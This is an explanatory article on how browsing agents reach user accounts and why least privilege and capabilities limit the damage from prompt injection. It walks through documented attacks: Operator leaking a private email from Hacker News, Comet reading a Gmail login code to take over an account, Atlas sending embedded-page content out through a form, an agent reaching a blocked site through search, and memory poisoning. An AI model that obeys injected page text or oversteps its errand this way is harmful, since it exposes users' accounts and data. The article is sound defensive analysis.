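# Browsing agents with the user's logins or with limited credentials of their own

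## How a browsing agent gets access to accounts

A browsing agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. People ask such agents to compare flights, fill in forms or order groceries. An agent can read public pages without logging in, but it needs account access to use a calendar, a mailbox or a bank account. It can use the logins the user already has open, hold a separate credential that permits only certain actions, or have an account of its own. The option its developer and user choose heavily affects how much damage a mistaken or manipulated agent can do. Since at least the 1970s, security researchers have studied how much permission a program should have while it works for someone.

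### How a website recognises a signed-in user

HTTP, the protocol browsers and websites use to exchange pages, doesn't connect one request with the next, so a site that needs to recognize its users has to keep track of them itself. Most sites use a cookie, a small piece of data that the server gives to the browser and the browser sends back with later requests. *Using HTTP cookies*, from MDN, a widely used reference for web developers, describes the usual sequence. The user submits a name and password, and if they are correct, the server replies with a cookie that contains a session ID. When the user moves to another page of the same site, the browser sends the cookie with the request. The server looks up the ID and, if it is still valid, returns the page personalized with that user's data.

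The ID is only a string of characters. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the technical standard for cookies, uses the example of a cookie named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. The characters have no meaning outside the server, which keeps a record under them of who signed in. Anyone else who got hold of the string could present it and pass for the user, so the value has to stay secret and be too random to guess. A session is the period in which a site treats a browser as a signed-in user, and the session cookie is the secret value that identifies that user. (MDN uses "session cookie" in another sense, for a cookie without an expiry date.)

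The browser attaches the cookie automatically, so a user or a program driving the browser can click "Save" without finding the cookie, copying it or knowing that it exists. Barth therefore classes cookies as a form of ambient authority, which is permission that applies to any request a program makes, and contrasts them with capabilities, which are references that themselves carry the right to use what they name. MDN's *Session management* explains that a browser will not send one site's cookie to a different site. A browser signed in to ten sites thus holds at least ten cookies, each valid at only one site, and whoever controls the browser can use them all.

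Sessions also end, but often only after a long time. Barth suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier, and many sites set cookies that survive a browser restart. A site can end a session after a period of inactivity, or ask for the password again before a risky step such as changing the password.

### Access tokens, scopes and consent screens

Sometimes a program needs to reach an account without going through the user's browser. The standard example, from *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), is a printing service that needs the photos a customer keeps on a photo-sharing site. In the older arrangement, the customer gave the printing service her password. The service had to store it and could do anything in her account that she could. She could shut the service out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other service that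 relied on it.

OAuth is the standard for letting one application act on a user's account at another service without giving it the password. The user signs in at the service that holds the account, and that service shows a consent screen where she can approve or refuse the application's request for access. If she approves, the application receives an access token, a string that it sends with its requests. The token has a limited lifetime and one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading a calendar.

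According to Google's help pages, an app with permission for only a user's Calendar data cannot access that person's Photos or Contacts. The user can also withdraw the permission later without changing their password or affecting any other app.

### The agent's loop and prompt injection

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browsing agent as a loop. The user gives it a task once, in ordinary language. At each step, the surrounding software turns the current page into a form the model can read, and the model returns one or more actions: go to an address, click something, type something, or finish. The software carries these out in a browser, and the loop repeats with the changed page. Some agents read the page's underlying code, some look at a screenshot, and some do both. Older browser automation tools ran fixed scripts that broke when a site moved a button. An agent's model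 chooses each action based on what is on the page, so the agent can work on sites its developers never saw.

According to *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), browser agents are especially exposed to prompt injection because the page is both where the agent acts and part of the input to its reasoning. Prompt injection is text in a page or message that a model treats as an instruction although its user did not give it. The user's task and a stranger's comment under an article both reach the model as text.

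Text planted on web pages to instruct AI systems can be harmless. In 2026 Google published the results of a search for such text in Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion web pages. One site had an invisible note in its source code instructing AI systems to change their conversational tone, which would only make an assistant that obeyed sound odd. Other notes were meant to steal data or delete the user's files. Google found few of these, and they were crude, but detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and the archive leaves out most social media.

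An injected instruction can also give the agent a different task. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to post a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults in it. The discussion page contains a line that tells the agent to follow a link instead. If the agent follows such an instruction, the possible effects depend on what it has access to.

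### The user's signed-in browser

A user might ask a browsing agent to "move my dentist appointment to Friday". The dentist has already agreed to the new time, so the agent only needs to change the entry in the user's Google Calendar. While doing this, the agent opens the dental practice's website to check the Friday opening hours, and that page may contain an injected instruction.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent runs in the user's everyday browser. When asked to move an appointment, it can open the calendar and change the date without logging in, because the browser attaches the user's session cookie to every request. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) classifies agents by the kind of browser they run in, and agents that users install as browser extensions fit this arrangement. Such an agent can use the open tabs and active sessions and, depending on its permissions,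 files on the computer.

If the text on the dental practice's page misled this agent, it could reach anything the user can reach at any site where the user is still logged in. A Google sign-in gives access to the user's mail, stored documents and photos as well as the calendar. The same browser may well be logged in to a shop, the user's employer and a bank. The remaining barriers are those the user also faces at each site, such as an expired session or a request for the password before a sensitive change. These barriers are weaker if the browser fills in saved passwords automatically, a feature that *The Verifiable Action Card* lists among those found in real systems.

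To give a browsing agent access through their own logins, a user installs the agent and stays signed in. When the agent clicks something in the user's online calendar, for example, the calendar service receives an ordinary request with a valid session cookie. The cookie doesn't show whether the agent or the user clicked.

### A token for the calendar

The agent can instead hold an access token that covers only the calendar. To change the event's date, it sends a request with the token attached to the Calendar API, Google's interface for programs, so it doesn't need to use the calendar's web page. It can look up the opening hours in a browser that is not signed in to any account.

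Before an agent can request access to a user's Google account, its developer must register the application with Google and declare which scopes it will ask for. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scopes that will work, and says users agree more readily to limited, clearly described requests. The user then signs in, reads the request on the consent screen, and approves it. For some apps, the user can also set when the access expires.

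What a misled agent could do depends on the scope. Google's published scopes for Calendar range from seeing only when the user is free to seeing, editing, sharing and permanently deleting every calendar the user has access to. To move an appointment, the agent needs something in between, such as the scope Google describes as "View and edit events on all your calendars". With that token, an agent following an injected instruction could read and change any appointment on any of the user's calendars. The token would not give it access to the user's mail or photos, or let it rebook on the dental practice's own website.

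Google issued the token to a specific application with a specific account holder's approval, so the calendar service can link the change to both the application and the account holder. The application also appears by name on a page of the user's Google Account, where the user can remove it.

### An account of the agent's own

An agent can also have its own email address and Google account, much as a human assistant would. Somebody has to create the account first. To share a calendar with the agent, according to Google's *Share your calendar*, the user opens the calendar's settings, adds the agent's address under "Shared with", chooses a permission level and sends the invitation. Somebody, or the agent itself, then has to follow the link in the email that arrives. For a work or school calendar, the administrator decides whether the user may share it.

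Once that is done, the agent signs in like anyone else. It may well use a session cookie, as the user's browser does, but the cookie is for a session on the agent's own account. In that account, the dentist appointment appears as an event on another person's calendar that the agent has permission to edit.

Google's *Choose what others can do with your calendar* compares five permission levels. The lowest shows only when the owner is busy. Two middle levels allow changes to events, and the difference between them could matter for this task because the lower one shows private events only as busy blocks, which the other party cannot edit. A user who marks medical appointments private would have to grant the higher one. An agent at that level that followed an injected instruction could read and rewrite every event on the shared calendar, see the guest lists and permanently empty the trash. It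 could not delete the calendar or share it with more people, since only the top level permits that. It also could not reach the user's mail or any calendars the user has not shared. The agent's own account is exposed, however, including its mailbox and any calendars that other people have shared with it.

The calendar service can tell the two parties apart here because one account owns the calendar and another changed the event. But the sharing doesn't show whether the second account belongs to a program or to a person, such as a spouse or secretary.

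### Mixed arrangements

Many agents do not fit just one of these descriptions. Shapira and colleagues describe agents that start a fresh browser on the user's computer, without the user's cookies. Such an agent has no account access at first, but if the task requires a login, the user can sign in by hand or include a password in the instructions. The agent then works in the user's session at that site. Other agents run in a remote browser on a company's servers, isolated from the user's machine. OpenAI's Operator, which Shapira and colleagues tested, still let users enter credentials during a session and could preserve them for later ones. After some weeks of use, a browser that started empty may hold many of the same logins as the user's own.

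An agent can also use different credentials for different parts of one errand. It might move the calendar entry with a token, then log in to the dental practice's website as the patient to rebook the appointment, because the practice offers no tokens and no way to share an account. An agent with its own account might also hold a token for that account, so that a program other than its browser can read the shared calendar.

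## The capability argument against ambient authority

An agent in the user's signed-in browser can use every login the user has open, even for a task that needs none of them. Security researchers objected to arrangements of this kind decades before browsing agents existed. Applied to a browsing agent, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The agent works for its user, but it also reads text that strangers wrote.
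2. The model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from a stranger's, so a stranger can sometimes choose what the agent does next.
3. In a signed-in browser, each request carries the user's permissions at the site it goes to. A stranger who chooses the request therefore gets the use of those permissions.
4. If the agent holds only the permissions that someone gave it for the task, a stranger can still send it elsewhere, but it will have no special access there.
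5. Most tasks need only a small part of what the user can reach.

By this argument, an agent should hold permissions for its task rather than the user's sessions. This would limit what the agent can do if strangers mislead it, but it would not stop them from misleading it.

The argument matters less if attackers rarely succeed. In December 2025, Nolan reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas...* that OpenAI thinks some attacks on AI browsers are probably here to stay. According to ITPro, the company said that because agents can take many of the same actions as a user, the impact of a successful attack could be "just as broad". OpenAI puts much of its effort into making the model harder to mislead, and wants people to be able to trust an agent with their browser as they would trust a competent, security-aware colleague. A model that good would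 weaken the case for narrow permissions, though employers also restrict what trusted colleagues can access.

### Hardy's compiler

The classic example involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and Tymshare gave it permission to write in its home directory to save these statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing information because the compiler had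 permission to write there.

Hardy found no good way to fix this in the compiler's code. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse to write to its own home directory either, since some users might have legitimate access to it, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a way for a program to specify whether it was using its own permission or the user's. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of permission, and the company also had permissions that had nothing to do with files.

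Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having permissions from two sources and no way to keep them apart. He called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that holds authority from one party and is led by another to misuse it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines this formally. It writes a privilege as a pair (o, r), where o is an object, such as a file, and r is a right, such as writing to it. A confused deputy occurs when a user U lacks the privilege (o, r), a deputy D has it, and D exercises it as a consequence of a request from U. At Tymshare, o was the billing file and r was the right to write to it.

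### Designation and authorization

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains such failures by separating two parts of a request, designation and authorization. Designation identifies the resource, and authorization is the right to use it. The Tymshare user supplied the designation by typing the name of the billing file. The authorization came from the company, which had given it to the compiler for another purpose.

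Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone with the right to enter. If a stranger sends such a person to the wrong door, it still opens. Files on Unix systems work this way. A program asks for a file by name without presenting any particular credential, and the system grants or refuses the request.

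A capability is an unforgeable reference that both designates a resource and authorizes its use. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and each user passes it another for the debugging output. A user who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for that file, and so cannot name it as the output file. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority".

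Miller and colleagues distinguish keys from capabilities, which combine designation and authority. A person must choose a key before using it, so the authority is not ambient, but anyone can point to a door without having its key. By that test, an OAuth access token is closer to a key. An agent must deliberately attach its calendar token to a request, but it names the event separately, so Hardy's confused deputy problem remains within the token's scope. Miller and colleagues consider confused deputies nearly impossible to avoid under ambient authority, easier to avoid with keys, and easiest to avoid when designation and authority are inseparable.

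### Cookies as ambient authority

Barth's cookie standard applies the same analysis to the web. A URL designates a page or other resource, and the cookie authorizes the request. The browser adds the cookie automatically, even when someone else supplied the URL. In an attack called cross-site request forgery, a page on the attacker's site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, for example by submitting a form. The browser attaches the visitor's cookie for that site, so the server may carry out the request as though the visitor had authorized it, even though the attacker never sees the cookie.

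As an alternative, Barth suggests treating URLs as capabilities by putting the secret in the address, so that only someone who knows the secret can request the page. Some document-sharing links work this way, opening the document for anyone who has the link. Barth adds that the approach is "not a panacea". One weakness is that people forward such links.

That passage on ambient authority dates from 2011, and two newer texts repeat it word for word. One is Bingler's *Cookies* (2026), the successor to Barth's standard. The IESG, the group that approves internet standards, approved it in December 2025, according to the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025). The other is van Kesteren and Hofmann's *Cookies* (2026), a draft meant to replace both Barth's and Bingler's documents.

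The successor also describes a defence that Barth's text lacks. A site can mark a cookie as "SameSite", and in strict mode the browser withholds that cookie from requests that start on another site. Bingler calls this a robust defence against cross-site request forgery. It offers little protection when the agent is misled, because the agent can open the site and click around in it as the user would. If the agent arrives through a link on another site, the browser may withhold the cookie at first, but it sends the cookie with the next click inside the site because that is a same-site request.

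### The GitHub issue and the Hacker News account

In early 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether a web page could make OpenAI's Operator leak private data from a site where its user was signed in. His blog post *ChatGPT Operator* (Embrace The Red) describes the results, and *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses one of them as its main example of an attack. In that test, the user asked Operator to investigate a GitHub issue, a page for discussing a fault in a project. The project was public, so anyone could post an issue, and this one contained instructions for the agent. Operator followed them to the user's account settings on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers where the user was signed in. It copied the user's private email address and typed it into a page that the attacker controlled.

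Rehberger used a demonstration account and reported his findings to OpenAI. The technique also worked on Booking.com, where the agent leaked the user's address and phone number. The attack had stopped working by the time he published. It had depended on the user's earlier logins, which Operator kept by default. Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the test that February, pointed out that users could erase the cookies by hand but easily forget to.

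The case fits the formal definition of a confused deputy. The person who wrote the issue had no right to read the settings page, the agent did, and the agent read it because of what that person wrote. With other credentials, the same misled agent would have had a different reach:

| What the agent holds | The Hacker News email address | Other private data | Changes it could make |
|---|---|---|---|
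| All the user's sessions | Within reach | Anything the user can see at any signed-in site | Anything the user can change, unless a site or the agent's safeguards intervene |
| A GitHub token, in a browser with no logins | Out of reach | Whatever the token covers on GitHub, possibly including private projects | Whatever the token permits, such as posting comments |
| No credentials | Out of reach | Only what the user wrote in the task | Only what an anonymous visitor can do |

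Anyone can read an issue in a public project without logging in, so the agent needed no credentials for this task. If the user had also asked it to post a reply, it would have needed permission to write on GitHub. An agent without credentials could still have obeyed the injected text and gone to the attacker's page, but it would have had very little information to enter there.

The Hacker News address would also have been safe in a separate browser signed in only to GitHub, even though that browser's GitHub cookie would still be ambient authority. Rehberger recommended separate accounts for experiments or particular uses. So the example mainly supports least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Joining designation to authorization would make a difference inside GitHub, where an attacker might want the agent to open one of the user's private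 projects. A GitHub cookie or a broad token would allow that, but a capability for this one issue would not.

Forbidding particular sites is difficult because a list of forbidden targets has to anticipate every way of reaching them. In preliminary experiments with another agent, browser-use, Meng and colleagues blocked it from going directly to Hacker News, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Hardy had met a similar difficulty when he considered banning file names. Meng and colleagues instead propose limiting the HTTP requests that the browser sends.

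### Misusing a permission the task needs

An agent can still do harm with a capability for exactly the right resource. In the dentist example, the agent might hold only a capability for a single calendar event. An injected instruction on the dental practice's website could make it move the appointment to the wrong day.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that this limit is general. They defined a small programming language in which trusted code and an attacker's code take turns and share storage. A program in this language is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every storage location the attacker wants to overwrite, the attacker either cannot affect the value that ends up there or could have written that value there directly.

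Capabilities pass this test when the attacker has to supply the reference to the target, as Hardy's user did with the file name, but fail when the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. In the proof's simplest case, a deputy copies a value from a location the attacker can change into one the attacker cannot. The attacker puts 42 in the first location, and the deputy copies it into the second without receiving any capability from the attacker.

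Rajani and colleagues show that provenance tracking can close this gap. The system labels each value with the parties whose data influenced it, and blocks attacker-influenced values from being written to protected locations. The full version also tracks indirect influence, such as when a value determines which branch of a program runs, and prevents every confused deputy attack in their language.

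An agent that followed this rule strictly would be of little use for many errands. For example, the practice's opening hours should influence the date in the calendar, but they come from a page the user doesn't control. Rajani and colleagues allow for such cases by letting a programmer "endorse" parts of a program that are meant to use outside input. Their example is the compiler's bill, which a user should be able to increase by submitting a longer program. The developer of a browsing agent would have to decide in advance which outside text may affect which actions, which is hard when the model reads everything together. CELLMATE checks whether a policy permits a request, but not whether untrusted text caused it.

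An agent with several capabilities can also use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues concede that a program without ambient authority can still be a confused deputy, for example if it tries each of its capabilities until one works. They recommend that the program label each capability with its purpose on receiving it and use it only for that purpose. Conventional software can follow this rule exactly, but in an agent the model may well choose the credential after reading the attacker's text, which could influence the choice.

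According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents differ from the older cases partly because their decisions are probabilistic and depend on the text in front of the model. The attacker's request also arrives as content in a document or an email, whereas Hardy's user gave the compiler an explicit command. And the authority may pass through a chain of people, agents and services. In the paper's example, a user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. *Proof-of-Continuity* raises the same problem for tokens generally, since whoever holds a token can use all the access it grants, regardless of which request prompted the use.

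Defenders of capabilities can answer that the software around the model should enforce these limits. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the holder of a capability should be able to derive a weaker one to pass on, but never a stronger one. The design also restricts each agent to the permissions that everyone before it in the chain has. In the invoice case, the finance agent would have received only permission to read, so the payment would have failed regardless of what was in the message. This restriction would not help a user who had asked the agent to pay the invoices, because the task would then require permission to pay.

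### Choosing which permissions to hand over

A general-purpose assistant might answer mail, book a trip and file an expense claim in one afternoon. If it receives capabilities for all of this at the start and keeps them, it can reach nearly as much as an agent working in the user's signed-in browser.

The usual reply is to grant permissions for each errand separately. Miller and colleagues point out that traditional systems mostly attach permissions to whole user accounts, while capability systems can give every running copy of a program its own permissions. An assistant could then begin each errand with only the permissions it needs for that errand. The user could also take access back early by giving the assistant a reference to an intermediary rather than to the resource itself. The intermediary forwards requests until the user tells it to stop.

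These benefits disappear if the old permissions remain alongside the new ones. A calendar token protects nothing when the agent also controls a browser signed in to the same Google account. Hardy warned in 1988 that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both, and he argued for building on capabilities from the start. He also reported that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent traditional ones and performed very well, though he worked for Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. Developers of browsing agents cannot start from scratch because the sites they need already rely on cookies.

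Somebody also has to decide what access each task needs. For a compiler this is easy, because the user knows where the output should go. UT Austin's teaching slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a version in which a small launcher program opens the output file and passes the compiler only the resulting handle. But a person who gives a browsing agent a one-sentence task may not know which accounts it will involve.

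In 2012, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues argued in *User-Driven Access Control* that asking users to approve a list of permissions works badly. They cited studies that found people pay little attention to the permission lists Android apps show at installation, and understand them poorly. Prompts at the moment of use seem pointless when the user already wants the action, so people learn to ignore them.

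Roesner and colleagues proposed treating the user's ordinary actions as grants of permission. A file picker already does this when the application receives only the file the user selects. They extended the idea with access control gadgets, buttons that a trusted part of the system supplies and applications place in their own windows. Clicking the camera gadget takes a picture and gives the application access to that picture. The operating system activates a gadget only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an application cannot make one appear just as the user is about to tap and capture that tap. Only 5% of the popular Android applications they studied needed permanent access to the user's resources.

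This is a good answer to who decides, because the user designates a resource and authorizes access to it in one step. Someone giving an agent the dentist errand could pick the appointment from a list, which would take about as much effort as describing it, and the system could turn that choice into a capability for that one event.

The design only partly carries over to browsing agents. It relies on clicks from the user's own mouse, keyboard or touchscreen, and it forbids applications from generating input for one another. A browsing agent clicks on the user's behalf, so the picker would have to sit somewhere the agent cannot click. The 5% figure also comes from applications whose users are at the screen and using it, whereas many people give an agent an errand so that they can do something else. Roesner and colleagues allow for some absences by letting users schedule access for certain times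 or places. But an agent may discover halfway through a booking form that it needs the user's insurance number. It then has to wait for the user to come back and pick the document, unless the user gave it wider access at the start.

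## What logins current agentic browsers give the agent

An agentic browser is a browser with a browsing agent built in. These browsers, and the extensions and hosted services that compete with them, differ in whose sessions the agent can use.

Shapira and colleagues matched their attacks to the browser the agent runs in: the user's own, a clean one that starts with no logins, or one hosted by the company that makes the agent. One attack made the agent join an online meeting with the camera and microphone on. It relied on permission the user had already given a site such as Google Meet, so it targeted only extensions in the user's own browser. The attack for extracting personal information targeted both extensions and hosted browsers that keep logins between tasks.

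Hermes, an agent from the AI developer Nous Research, uses a clean local browser by default. Each session gets a temporary profile, which is the browser's store of cookies, history and settings. The profile starts without any logins, and nothing in it persists after the session. A misled agent therefore has few accounts to misuse, but the user has to log in again each time a task needs an account. Hermes can also be set to use the user's real profile.

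### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. One of their test pages said that a person named Alice liked pigs if the browser sent a particular cookie, and cows if it did not. Every agent could answer "pigs", so each was either reading the page the user had open or reloading it with the user's cookies. In OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, the mode in which the agent acts by itself first had to be switched to a "logged in" setting.

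All seven could therefore see pages as the signed-in user saw them, but they differed in how strictly they kept websites separate. Browsers normally do this with the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. An origin is roughly a website's address, and the policy stops a page from one origin reading or changing a page from another. If a user has a bank's site and an attacker's site open together, the attacker's page cannot read the bank's. The policy also applies when one page embeds another in a frame, as many sites do with advertisements. But an agent that can read both pages can carry information between them.

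Roesner and Kohlbrenner put one animal on the main page and another in a frame from a different domain, then asked what Alice liked. They ran similar tests with open tabs and text boxes:

| Agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's open tab | Types into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Through chat memory | After permission to switch to Agent Mode |
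| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

A "no" means only that the agent did not perform the action in repeated attempts. Sometimes the software made it impossible, and sometimes the model may have refused, in which case a different prompt might work. Firefox's limits were clearly in the software, which gave the model only the main page's text when the user clicked a "Summarize page" button. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, had the widest powers. It could run its own JavaScript on the main page and inside frames from other sites. Both it and Atlas in Agent Mode could read a password that the screen showed as dots.

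Roesner and Kohlbrenner used these abilities to build a working attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user visits the attacker's page, which has another site's page embedded in it, and asks for a summary. The attacker's page contains instructions for the agent to include the embedded content and type the summary into a form, which then submits itself and sends the content to the attacker. The attack also worked in the other direction, with the embedded frame taking content from the page around it. That version is probably more dangerous, because many sites with private data block embedding or have login cookies that don't work when embedded, while pages routinely embed advertisements from strangers.

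Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, since they could read the frame and type into the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried only a crude injection on them, in which the page contained plain instructions and the user asked the agent to do what the page specified. The three browsers refused, while Atlas in Agent Mode obeyed. In a separate demonstration, Claude for Chrome changed a page on the instructions of an embedded frame, but only after the user confirmed. The study is good evidence of what a successful injection could do in these products, but not of how often one would succeed.

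The vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That objection is partly fair, because the demonstration used a simplified injection. But if the agent can read across sites, keeping those sites separate depends entirely on the model's resistance to injection, and OpenAI expects some injections to keep working.

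One risk they describe doesn't require injection. Late in the tests, Comet listed animals that Alice liked from pages on different sites, because it remembered earlier conversations and visits. A fake bank page could similarly leave a false phone number in an agent's memory, and the agent might offer that number weeks later when the user asks how to reach the bank, even if the user has logged out of the bank.

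The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On a web page for the public, Roesner and Kohlbrenner ask instead for caution, above all with Claude for Chrome, and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. (Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped fund the work.)

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes working attacks on products it doesn't name because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It mainly recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* found that existing products often violate the policy even when nobody is attacking them. It proposes SOPGuard, which enforces the policy on the agent and slowed the open-source browser BrowserOS only slightly. But an agent can hardly follow the policy as strictly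 as a web page does, because errands like the dentist appointment require using information from one site on another.

A working injection existed for at least Comet before the seven-browser study. *Agentic Browser Security*, which Chaikin and Sahib published in August 2025 for Brave, a competitor of Perplexity, describes it. A user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button for summarizing the page. One comment contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. The agent followed them, opening the user's Perplexity account page and copying the email address. It then started a new login to Perplexity, at a slightly altered web address where the existing session did not apply, so that Perplexity emailed a one-time code. The user was signed in to Gmail, so the agent could open the mailbox and read the code. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the comment, which let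 the attacker take over the Perplexity account. Brave reported the flaw on July 25, and Perplexity's first fix two days later was incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested that the flaw was gone, but after publication Brave found that the fix was still incomplete.

### How vendors withhold logins

Comet did not need a Gmail session to summarize a Reddit page. In a browser with no logins, the agent could not have read the code. Chaikin and Sahib recommended isolating agentic browsing from regular browsing. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas.

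Atlas had a logged-out mode. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in this mode used no existing cookies and was not logged in to any account without the user's specific approval. It therefore inherited none of the user's sessions and could not help with mail, calendars or anything else behind a login until the user approved one. The mode ended when OpenAI retired Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that the browser would stop working on August 9, 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it has gone.

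OpenAI now offers a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and uses none of the sessions on the user's device. An early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that the browser did not accept credentials and that a task would stop if a site required them. OpenAI has since added sign-in. The user types the password into a form that sends it straight to the remote browser, so the model does not see it. The session stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Hiding the password keeps the model from leaking it, but an agent that has been misled can still use the session to misuse the account.

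By default, the cloud browser asks before it visits a new website. The user can turn this off, but OpenAI does not recommend doing so. Signing in again at each site takes some effort, and the user has to trust OpenAI's computer with the sessions, which Notebookcheck points out are now somewhere the user cannot see.

The ChatGPT desktop app also has a built-in browser. It keeps its own cookies and, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, does not use the user's Chrome profile. For tasks that need that profile, OpenAI provides a Chrome extension that gives its Codex agent the signed-in sessions. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the built-in browser for public pages and the extension for sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn and a company's internal tools.

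The extension asks for permission before it interacts with each new site, and the user can allow the site for one chat, allow it permanently or refuse. A prompt like this might well have exposed the Comet attack, since a request to open Gmail would look odd to a user who had asked for a summary of a Reddit page. A user who had already allowed Gmail permanently would not have seen it.

Anthropic offers a similar choice in Claude Cowork, the part of its desktop app for longer tasks. Claude can work in the user's own Chrome, with the accounts already signed in there, or in a built-in browser that starts out separate from Chrome. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, updated in August 2026, describes a button for importing cookies from the user's browser. The user chooses which sites to import, and banking, email and single sign-on sites (where one login opens many services)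 are unchecked by default. These defaults are sensible, since an email session let the agent read the code in the Comet attack. But any login that the user imports or makes in the built-in browser stays available to Claude in later sessions on that computer. Anthropic tells users to be deliberate about where they sign in, and strongly advises against using either browser for financial accounts or medical information.

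Brave runs agentic browsing in a separate profile. It released a test version in December 2025, and Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) reported that the agent could not access cookies from the main browsing session. Thurrott's *Brave Makes New AI Browsing Mode Available for Early Testing* adds that the profile has its own logged-in state and caches, and that the user must start the mode manually. Brave said that many people are logged in to a bank or email account in their main profile, and that it wanted to keep attackers away from those accounts. Users therefore have to log in again in the separate profile for any task that needs an account.

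Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not test this mode because they used the ordinary release of Brave, whose assistant could read pages but not act on them. According to an undated Brave help page, AI browsing is available first in Nightly, the company's testing build, where users have to turn it on in settings. It is unclear whether the mode had reached ordinary users by late 2026.

In Chrome, Google leaves the user's sessions in place and limits which sites the agent can use during a task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner discuss these limits, called Agent Origin Sets, citing a Google post from December 2025. The agent should have access only to origins "related to the task at hand". For the dentist errand, that presumably includes the calendar and the practice's website, but not the user's bank. This is the most convenient of the restrictions because the user doesn't have to log in again, but it could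 interfere when a task turns out to need a site that wasn't included.

Deciding which sites are related to the task is difficult. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome does this, or how well its method withstands malicious input. If text on a Reddit page could make Chrome treat Gmail as part of the task, the limit would not have stopped an attack like the one on Comet. The agent also keeps the user's full session on permitted sites, so an agent that can move one appointment could also delete the whole calendar. Google may have changed the mechanism since that post, which describes Chrome in early 2026.

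Some products give the agent a separate workspace but not separate logins. Ego-Lite, from citrolabs, is a browser for people and AI agents to use side by side. The developer's *ego-browser* describes agents working "in their own isolated space, reusing the user's login state". The isolation keeps the agent and the user from competing for the browser, but the agent still has access to the user's accounts. Two agents in separate spaces would presumably have the same login, so finding it in both need not be a fault.

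### Why the user's own sessions are attractive

Inherited sessions work on almost any site without setup because the user has already entered the password and passed any second check, such as a code sent by text message. The website does not have to offer tokens or a way to share an account, and the agent's developer does not have to register with it. This matters most for small businesses' websites and companies' internal tools, which may never offer narrower access. OpenAI advises people to prefer a connected app when it supports the task directly, but many tasks have no such app.

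An agent in the user's own browser can also start from the pages the user already has open. Someone with three hotel pages open can ask which is cheapest and expects the agent to see all three, including any member prices. Anthropic recommends its Chrome extension for work "on a page in front of you" and keeps it as the default for Cowork users who already have it.

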